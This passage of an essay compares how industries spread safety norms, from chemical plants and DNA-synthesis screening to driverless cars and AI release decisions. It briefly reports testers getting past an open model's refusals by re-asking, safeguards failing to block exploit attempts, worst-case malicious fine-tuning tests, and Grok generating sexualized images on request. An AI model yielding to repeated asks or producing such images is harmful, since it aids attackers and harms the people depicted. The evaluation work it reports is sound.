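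Two studies found that certification had no measurable effect on pollution or accidents, though neither rules out a small benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible change due to the certification requirement. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found the same for the number and severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

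The disappointing results may be due to what the auditors check. They confirm that a company has a system for setting and pursuing safety and environmental goals, but the program sets no limit on emissions, so a company with modest goals and good paperwork could pass. Outside audits can catch a firm that breaks a rule, but they do little to make weak rules stricter.

The program has spread despite the weak evidence. About 60 national manufacturers' associations have joined, according to the Chemical Institute of Canada's *Responsible Care*.

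### The 2009 dispute over made-to-order DNA

A scientist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which builds the DNA and ships it. By 2010 about 50 companies offered gene-length DNA, mostly in the United States, Germany and China. Nearly all orders serve ordinary research, but a terrorist might try to buy part of a dangerous virus. *Double-Edged DNA* (Jonathan Tucker, Issues in Science and Technology, 2010) describes how the industry responded to this risk.

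Blue Heron Biotechnology, founded in Washington State in 2001, was one of the first suppliers to take precautions. It began by verifying its customers' identities. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, it also began using software to compare orders with the DNA of known pathogens. When the software found a close match, a staff expert assessed the risk and investigated the customer. By 2010 the company had found many orders for pathogen genes but no customer with bad intentions.

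Other suppliers adopted similar checks, though their methods varied and a few refused to screen. In June 2006 the *Guardian* reported that its journalists had ordered fragments of smallpox DNA from commercial suppliers, none of which had considered the orders suspicious. Oye (2012) argued in *Proactive and Adaptive Governance of Emerging Risks* that without this article the industry would have lost its motive to act. That may be true of the joint effort that followed, but Blue Heron had started screening years earlier.

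That summer Blue Heron and six other suppliers formed a consortium, which worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. The consortium depended on volunteers and gradually became inactive. In April 2007 five German companies founded the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), and by mid-2008 they had circulated a draft code based on the best existing practices.

In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and GENEART of Germany, proposed a cheaper method. Software would compare each order with a regularly updated list of dangerous sequences, and companies would no longer need experts to investigate close matches. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, called the dispute "a standards war that is a race to the bottom" in Erika Check Hayden's *Keeping Genes Out Of Terrorists' Hands* (2009), a report for *Nature*. Maurer had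 a stake in the dispute because he had helped write the German group's code. But other suppliers also objected that the automatic check was less capable than their existing screening, and by September its supporters had backed down.

The IASB completed its code at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in early November. *Gene-makers put forward security standards* (Lok, 2009) reports that the code requires a molecular biologist or similar expert to assess each match, and the company to verify the customer before filling a genuinely risky order. The five German companies and Generay Biotech of Shanghai adopted the code. GENEART and Blue Heron declined because they did not want to leave technical decisions to a group of experts who would not answer to the companies.

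Two weeks later GENEART, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript announced their own protocol. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* said that the five companies represented about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. Like the German group's code, their protocol required an expert to review suspicious orders, and Tucker found only minor differences between the two texts. The German group had let any interested company help draft its code, whereas the large suppliers wrote theirs in private and allowed only members to change it later.

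The two sides in this dispute are better described by market share than as incumbents and newcomers, because the whole industry was only about a decade old. The largest firms proposed the weaker check, and smaller firms defended the stricter one. The smaller firms won the argument over human review, but the largest kept control of the standard most of the market would follow. Leblebici and colleagues had found a similar division of roles in radio.

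### Why human review survived

The stricter side was defending what most suppliers already did. A company that dropped human review would have had to explain why it was lowering its standards, at a time when the FBI and the State Department were following the discussions. Large customers could also insist on screening, as the drug company AstraZeneca already did with its DNA suppliers.

Tucker thought suppliers had little to gain from cheating. Screening was cheap compared with their other costs, orders for pathogen DNA made up only about 1 percent of the market, and illegal sales could not support a business. A supplier that ignored the guidelines might also be sued if someone used its DNA in an attack. This account is plausible, but Tucker did not measure how much each incentive mattered. The savings from doing without experts were also large enough that the two biggest suppliers had proposed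 it.

The US government could have accidentally weakened the screening standard. In 2006 an advisory board recommended that the government require screening, but officials chose voluntary guidelines, partly because they feared binding rules would disadvantage American suppliers abroad. Critics considered the November 2009 draft of these guidelines weaker than either industry code. At a workshop in January 2010, one participant warned that firms that had wanted a cheap method would adopt the government's, forcing competitors to follow. An outside body can therefore lower a norm as well as raise it, if its approval gives companies an excuse to do less. The US health department later issued guidance that took account of comments from industry and the public.

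### Suppliers outside the codes

In 2010 most of China's leading suppliers had endorsed neither code. Tucker called the gap serious, because a single supplier that does not screen can make everyone less safe by selling to customers whom other companies turn away. Tucker also expected laboratories to start making more genes on their own machines, so the suppliers' codes would cover less of the market.

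The US government later tried to close part of the gap through its research budget, as Tucker had suggested. In a 2024 framework, the White House told agencies that fund research to require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. This gave suppliers a commercial reason to screen wherever they were based, unless they sold only to buyers without federal grants. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

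### Writing a norm without the power to enforce it

Leading firms in both industries could not punish a company that broke their norms, so compliance depended on how much it cost and who else demanded it. For chemical firms, cutting pollution can require new equipment or a different chemical process, while DNA-synthesis firms can review their few suspicious orders with some staff time and occasionally a lost sale. Expense matters less when a customer like AstraZeneca can leave a supplier that doesn't screen. Maurer observed that screening is not voluntary if suppliers have to do it to stay in the market.

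A norm is also easier to enforce when it requires a specific act. Under the large suppliers' protocol, a company must refuse certain orders outright and keep its screening records for at least eight years. The IASB considered sending its members fake orders to check whether they were screening. Nobody could have tested the chemical companies' promise of ongoing reductions this way, because the companies could have kept it with almost any reduction.

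There is better evidence about the chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, than about the DNA-synthesis codes. Chemical plants had to report what they released, and those reports showed that members were doing no better than other firms. The case for the DNA codes relies mostly on suppliers' promises and their reasons to keep them. Responsible Care also looked convincing on paper, with a chief executive's signature on every report, so promises alone don't show that the DNA codes work.

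## 2016 to 2026: driverless cars

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States have to report crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check some of what they say about safety. The industry's clear technical leader is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and became a separate company in 2016. Its best-known American followers have been Uber, Tesla and Cruise, which General Motors (GM) bought in 2016. GM is therefore a follower in this industry, although it is one of the world's oldest carmakers and about a century older than Waymo.

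This section covers four safety practices. A safety driver is a trained employee who sits in a test car and takes over when the software fails. In staged expansion, a company tests with safety drivers first, then without them, and lets the public ride last. Some companies publish their crash rates alongside those of human drivers. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a car is safe enough for a particular use.

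Waymo's recent launches follow the stages closely. In July 2026, Waymo said it was about to remove the specialist from behind the wheel in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, with only employees as riders at first. In Houston, it opened the service to people on a waiting list in February and to everyone else in August.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber treated the rules for self-driving tests much as it had treated taxi rules. In December 2016 it began offering rides in test cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state canceled the cars' registrations a week later, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no such permit.

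On the night of March 18, 2018, one of the cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a lighted road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 300 feet away. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the car could no longer stop before hitting her. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to soften a crash, and relied instead on the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

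The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber had removed several protections against such lapses. The company had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, and had cut each car's crew from two people to one. It rarely checked afterwards whether drivers had been paying attention, though it could, and it lacked staff with a background in safety management. Uber had adopted the industry's practice of using safety drivers without most of the supervision that made it work.

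After the crash, Uber restored the second crew member, monitored drivers' attention in real time and made Volvo's braking available during tests. In 2019 it published an outline of a safety case. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reported that the company had also promised to release more safety information. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the division to Aurora, a smaller self-driving company. Arizona changed less, and the NTSB criticized the state for having no safety review of applications to test self-driving cars and for making no effort to create one in the 20 months after the crash.

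### Cruise and its regulators

On October 2, 2023, soon after Cruise received permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of one of its robotaxis, which also hit her. The robotaxi failed to detect that she was underneath and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. She was seriously injured.

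Cruise employees tried to show regulators a video of the whole event the next day, but a poor internet connection kept freezing it. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the employees "remained silent" about the part the regulators probably could not see. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's conduct and concluded that nobody had intended to mislead the regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials.

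That conclusion seems too favorable to Cruise given what followed. Its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, had also left out the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million.

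The fines were trivial for a subsidiary of GM, but the suspension of Cruise's driverless permits in California, three weeks after the crash, was serious. Cruise stopped its cars across the country, cut 24 percent of its staff and lost nine senior figures, including its chief executive, as CarScoops reported. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, so the accident was not the only reason. But Cruise had lost a year because of it, while Waymo kept growing.

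### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Waymo has published more evidence about its safety than any of these followers. In a report on its first million miles with nobody behind the wheel, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough for a human driver to have reported to the police. Its September 2026 analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been, and in 95 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. The 82 percent reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,026.

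A difference this large is very unlikely to be luck. But Waymo chose the method and the human benchmark, and an average that includes drunk drivers is easier to beat than one limited to sober, attentive drivers. The benchmark on Waymo's safety data page is for surface streets, so the comparison doesn't show how safely its cars drive on freeways.

After its cars drove into freeway construction zones in May 2026, Waymo paused freeway service and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles for a software update. Miller (2026), in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, counted more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo prepared to return to Bay Area freeways at the end of July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to drive around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

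On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from all the state's freeways. It called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

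Waymo issued two more recalls on November 19, each covering what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars had entered 11 times between October 1 and November 9. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that at the end of November the company still had no fix except to keep its cars off freeways. The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the software update for this problem before it filed the recall.

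The 11 closed-lane incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not count against Waymo in its comparison of injury crashes, even though such incidents can endanger road workers. School buses raise a similar problem. NHTSA is investigating whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, and most of the violations came after the company said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating why a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

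These failures suggest that Waymo's staged expansion caught fewer problems than it should have, since the same type of error returned within months of a recall meant to correct it. They don't invalidate the evidence from surface streets, where Waymo still operates.

### Tesla's two systems

Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes while the owner watches the road. The owner is effectively the safety driver, without a second crew member. Since June 2025 Tesla has also run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, at first with an employee in each car to monitor it.

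On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service there with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla certified that the car met all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, partly to examine how far the certification depended on Tesla's judgment that some standards did not apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October, NHTSA began evaluating a petition about alleged speeding by Tesla's robotaxis in school zones.

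Tesla publishes crash rates for its supervised system and compares them with those of human drivers. But a human is also watching the road in these cars, so the comparison measures the software and the human together. The mix of roads also affects the comparison. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) puts city driving at 36 percent of the miles in Tesla's November 2025 report and 42 percent in its October 2026 report. Motorhead, a pseudonymous critic of the company, also argues that Tesla's methods understate crashes.

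Tesla has to report individual crashes to NHTSA, but through 2025 the regulator withheld the company's written descriptions of them as confidential at Tesla's request. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in the data for July 2026. Four were fatal, and the public had not known that the systems were involved. The count doesn't show whether the systems caused the crashes or how the crash rate compares with that of ordinary driving.

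Tesla has offered much thinner evidence for its robotaxis than Waymo has for its own. In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI said the fleet had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would have about 1.4 in 380,000 miles, and nearly a quarter of the time they would have none. A clean record over that distance is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers.

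The Cybercab was in eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). The crashes may be less serious than that number suggests. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service at about 5 miles an hour or less, and that the two with injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board. Without the number of miles driven, we can't calculate a crash rate.

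### Which practices spread

| Practice | Waymo | Followers | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety drivers | Uses them first in new cities and new car models | Uber cut the crew to one, then restored the second person after Tempe | California requires a safety driver in the first stage of testing |
| Staged expansion | Safety drivers, then employees as riders, then the public | Tesla began its Austin service with an employee in each car | California requires 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and 50,000 without |
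| Crash data | Compares its driverless cars with human drivers | Cruise published a similar comparison; Tesla publishes one for its supervised system | Companies must report crashes, and in California also miles driven |
| Safety case | Published its approach in 2023 | Uber published an outline in 2019 | California requires one for a permit |

The comparison with human drivers is the best candidate for direct imitation. In April 2023, two months after Waymo's report on its first million driverless miles, Cruise published its own comparison for the same distance. Cruise's conduct that October showed that publishing such a comparison reveals little about how open a company will be when something goes wrong. But Waymo can't claim to have introduced the safety case to its rivals, because engineers in other dangerous industries had used safety cases for decades and Uber published its outline four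 years before Waymo's paper.

California made safety cases compulsory in rules adopted on April 28, 2026. Each safety case must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV will evaluate it. According to the law firm Covington (2026), some commenters objected that the requirement went beyond the usual industry definition of a safety case, but the DMV disagreed. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV wrote that the required elements "reflect industry best practices", and it cited an industry consortium's work without crediting any one company. It also let manufacturers describe how their evidence supports the safety case instead of submitting all of it.

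The department stopped requiring companies to report every time a test driver switched off the software, as industry commenters had asked. Companies must now report the system failures that force a driver to take over. The old measure made companies with cautious drivers look worse, so the change was not necessarily regulatory capture.

The law requires far less test driving than the leader has done. A company can apply to carry the public in driverless cars after 100,000 test miles, a distance that most human drivers would cover without an injury crash. Meeting the minimum therefore can't show that a car is safe, so officials must rely mainly on the safety case. At the federal level, the NTSB recommended making safety self-assessments compulsory after the Tempe crash, but they were still voluntary in 2026.

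### What followers' accidents cost Waymo

The Tempe crash did some damage to the whole industry's reputation. In surveys by the motoring association AAA, the share of US drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in the spring of 2018. Waymo nevertheless kept testing in Arizona and began charging for rides near Phoenix that December. After Cruise's accident, California suspended only Cruise, and in March 2024 it allowed Waymo to expand its paid service to Los Angeles.

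Regulators could treat the companies separately because each needs its own permit and files its own crash reports. Chemical companies had no such protection after Bhopal, when they shared a reputation. Cruise's closure also helped Waymo by removing a competitor. Uber had once tested its own cars less carefully than the rest of the industry, but in 2025 it began offering Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta, and those rides depend on Waymo's testing practices.

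Waymo has to comply with California's stricter 2026 rules, and its rivals' accidents may have contributed to them. But San Francisco officials had complained about Waymo's cars as well as Cruise's, so it is hard to say how much the rivals were responsible for the rules. The state applied the freeway ban only to Waymo, because of Waymo's own errors.

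## 2019 to 2026: who decided how freely AI models are released

For most of the years since 2019, AI developers did not need permission to release a model, whereas Waymo needed a permit to drive on California's freeways, so the state could bar it from them. Each AI developer decided who could use its model and whether they could download the weights. Several leading developers held models back because they feared misuse, but rivals often released similar models within months.

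### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI (2019) warned in *Better language models and their implications* that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. OpenAI admitted that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

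OpenAI then adopted what it called staged release. It published a version about a quarter of the full size in May and one about half the full size in August, and outside researchers studied the larger versions before the public could download them. By August, OpenAI reported, the start-up Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had explicitly adopted similar approaches. AI21 Labs likewise released only a smaller version of its own text generator, and noted that it was equivalent in size to models already public. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review.

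OpenAI had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most kept their copies private, but two master's students at Brown University published a full-size version that August. They had no experience with language models. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The students adapted the code of Grover, a model whose largest version the Allen Institute had also held back. They justified the release by reasoning that many others could replicate GPT-2 too, and that such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

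OpenAI published the full model in November. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91, barely above the half-size version's 6.72. Another partner had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That could mean the delay worked or the model was never very dangerous. The second explanation is more likely, because the students' copy had been public for more than two months without any known disaster.

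The barrier that OpenAI relied on has since almost disappeared. In May 2024, code by the programmer Andrej Karpathy could train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). Two months later, Karpathy reproduced the full-size model for $672.

OpenAI did not repeat the experiment with its next model, GPT-3. In 2020 it kept the model's weights private and sold access over the internet, which it said would make misuse easier to stop and help pay for its research. Most leading developers now do the same, so the part of OpenAI's caution that lasted also earned money.

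### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI was similarly careful with DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The company kept the weights private, gave access to a small group of testers, and blocked violent, sexual and political images. Stability AI, a London start-up, then released a rival, Stable Diffusion, that anyone could download.

| Date in 2022 | Company | What it did |
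|---|---|---|
| April 6 | OpenAI | Presented DALL-E 2 and opened a waiting list |
| July 20 | OpenAI | Began inviting a million people from the list |
| August 22 | Stability AI | Published Stable Diffusion's weights |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Ended the waiting list |
| November 3 | OpenAI | Let developers build DALL-E 2 into their own products |

Stability AI had also planned a gradual release, starting with a version that ran on its own servers. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after that version became available, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A company that plans to publish weights later therefore has to keep them secure until then.

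OpenAI dropped its waiting list 37 days after Stable Diffusion became freely available, but the timing doesn't prove that one caused the other. OpenAI had started to widen access a month before Stable Diffusion's release, and another newcomer, Midjourney, had opened its image generator to the public in July. OpenAI said it dropped the list because it had improved its filters by watching how people used the product. Competition probably affected the timing, since a waiting list drives away more customers when they can go elsewhere, but OpenAI has not confirmed this in any public document.

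OpenAI also loosened only part of its policy. It never published DALL-E 2's weights, and it kept most of its content rules for years. In March 2025 it relaxed some of those rules, letting ChatGPT make pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out.

Stability AI later became more cautious but could not undo its first release. In November 2022 it filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2. Many users disliked the result and stayed with the earlier version, which they already had on their computers. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were producing pictures of child sexual abuse with open image models, which OpenAI's filters did not cover.

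### LaMDA and ChatGPT

Google presented LaMDA, a chatbot that could talk about almost any subject, in May 2021. Two of its creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed the company to release it. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives had refused because the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 to found their own company. By August 2022 Google was letting small groups try LaMDA in a few narrow demonstrations.

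OpenAI released ChatGPT to everyone on November 30, 2022. CNBC reported that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told a staff meeting two weeks later that Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because it faced more "reputational risk" if its chatbot gave wrong answers. Unlike OpenAI, which had few customers, Google had a search business to protect.

Google changed course within weeks. In January 2023 the *New York Times* described an internal presentation in which the company said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to accept and proposed a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether products were fair and ethical. Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6 and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on March 21.

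That April, Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard had found it often gave false or dangerous advice, and that one had begged Google not to launch it. Members of Google's review team judged that Bard was not ready, but their manager, Jen Gennai, overruled them, according to Bloomberg's sources. Gennai replied that a group of senior leaders had made the decision and had approved only a limited, experimental launch.

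This is better evidence of cause than the dates of DALL-E 2's release, because Google's own documents linked its new policy on risk to the new competition. Dean's worry was also justified. After an error appeared in an advertisement for Bard, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in value in one day. Google continued anyway, presumably because it thought waiting would do it more harm.

In October 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later even without ChatGPT, but its version still had too many problems in 2022. If so, OpenAI mainly brought Google's decision forward. Nobody published model weights in this episode, so a rival can weaken a firm's caution just by attracting users.

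### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's return to open weights

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, and its license let anyone use or change it. The paper released with R1 reported no tests for severe risks.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a question session on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a change was not its highest priority. On August 5, OpenAI published two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Altman told CNBC that month that if OpenAI had not done so, the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. DeepSeek was not the only influence, since Meta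 had been publishing strong open-weight models since 2023, but Altman's remarks are strong evidence that Chinese competition mattered to OpenAI's decision.

OpenAI released gpt-oss differently from how DeepSeek released its model. It had delayed gpt-oss in July to run more safety tests. Testing the original version of a model shows little about what a determined criminal could make of it by retraining it, so OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version itself. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes this method, which OpenAI called malicious fine-tuning.

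For biology, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating a threat, rewarding success and letting it use a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code in hacking competitions, where the aim is to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below the "High" risk level in its safety framework. On some biological tasks, gpt-oss did slightly better than existing open-weight models, but OpenAI concluded that it did not substantially advance what such models could do.

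The comparison with existing open models is reasonable for a single release, because a criminal gains little from a model no better than one already on the internet. Over many releases, however, each model could raise the baseline for the next. If ten models in a row were each 5 percent more capable than the best open model before them, the tenth would be 63 percent more capable than the model they started from. OpenAI's rule partly protects against this because it also uses a fixed risk level. The DeepSeek policy that TechNode described uses a similar comparison.

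R1 thus led OpenAI to publish weights, but OpenAI still decided how to test them. The tests were expensive but did not stop the release, so they don't show whether OpenAI would have withheld an open model that failed.

### Restricted access to Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands that the software's makers did not know about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave access to 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair that software first. Anthropic said it would hold the model back until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking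 risks* (2026).

OpenAI and Google introduced restrictions of their own over the following months.

| Company | Restricted model, 2026 | Who could use it at first | What the public could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 12 partners and more than 40 other organizations | Earlier Claude models |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber, April | Vetted security firms, organizations and researchers | GPT-5.4 with safeguards |
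| OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber, May | Defenders of critical infrastructure | GPT-5.5 with safeguards |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5, June | Selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers | Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with safeguards |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, July | Governments and trusted partners | Ordinary Gemini models |

OpenAI gave different reasons from Anthropic's. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that risk depends on who is using a model as well as on what it can do. It planned to verify the identities of thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and to give those it trusted most a version that refused fewer requests. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity" (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*,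 2026). OpenAI had earlier called Anthropic's restriction "fear-based marketing", according to eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*.

OpenAI started its program for trusted users in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it was not simply copying Anthropic. On the day of the announcement, a source told Axios that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small set of companies. The two developers faced the same danger at about the same time, and both sold access through their own servers, which made it easy to choose their customers.

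OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed more about access for the general public. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that these two models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured. OpenAI relied on safeguards that block requests such as stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), it explained that the restricted version, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, was mainly more permissive and was not meant to be much more capable.

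Anthropic moved to a similar arrangement in June. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and had it pass risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, as Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. By then Project Glasswing had grown to roughly 200 organizations. Anthropic had said from the beginning that it was waiting for safeguards, so the release is not good evidence that it gave in to competition, though OpenAI's example may have encouraged it.

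Google's reasons were closer to Anthropic's. Popa and Flynn (2026) wrote in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* that limited access would give defenders a "head start", the same words Anthropic had used in April. The phrase is too common to prove imitation, and Google credited neither rival. In September Google gave more than 650 partners access to a newer model. Flynn (2026) wrote in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that partners had to limit the model to their own security staff and protect their accounts with more than a password.

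### The open-weight models that followed

Chinese developers of open-weight models released them more freely. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole computer networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. A long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with Anthropic's models.

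British and American government testers then examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that it was better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws but well behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not block the attempts. In November, Moonshot published the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest one. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos 5 therefore delayed general access to that level of ability by about five months.

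The value of those months is disputed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He estimated that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model from Z.ai, had reached the same level, and little had changed in the month after its release. He was less sure by October 30, after a wave of serious software flaws had become public. Epoch AI had also used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a Firefox user who merely visited it.

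The quiet month is weak evidence for Lambert's original claim, because GLM-5.3 appeared after defenders had spent most of the spring and summer using Mythos Preview and its rivals to repair software. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before any of that work. But the flaws disclosed in October don't prove the opposite, because defenders may have found many of them, and a flaw is only one of several things an attacker needs.

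### When an open release undoes another firm's caution

An open release undermines a rival's restrictions most when the open model is equally good at the harmful task, because a criminal can use the open model instead. OpenAI could stop people from making sexual fakes with DALL-E 2, but after Stable Diffusion was openly released in August 2022, anyone with a suitable computer could make them with that model.

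When a company restricts a model and an equivalent open model appears later, the value of the restriction depends on what people do with the delay. In an invented example, a restricted model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and defenders with access to it repair 20 percent of the remaining flaws each month. If the open model appears after seven months, attackers will find about 210 flaws left, and if it appears after four, about 410. The example leaves out new flaws and any that attackers find by other means, but it shows why a shorter gap matters and why a company that withholds a model from everyone, defenders included, gains much less from waiting. Defenders could do more with the delay in 2026 than in 2019, because people can patch software but could do little to prepare readers for machine-written text.

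Caution also remains useful when the harm comes from a company's own product. Open image models had been able to undress people in photographs for years before xAI's chatbot Grok began doing it on request on the social network X around the start of 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. Few of the people who requested them would have installed an image model at home. A large company's safeguards can therefore prevent much casual misuse, whatever its rivals have published, even when they can't stop a determined criminal.

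## 2023 to 2026: how published safety frameworks spread between AI companies

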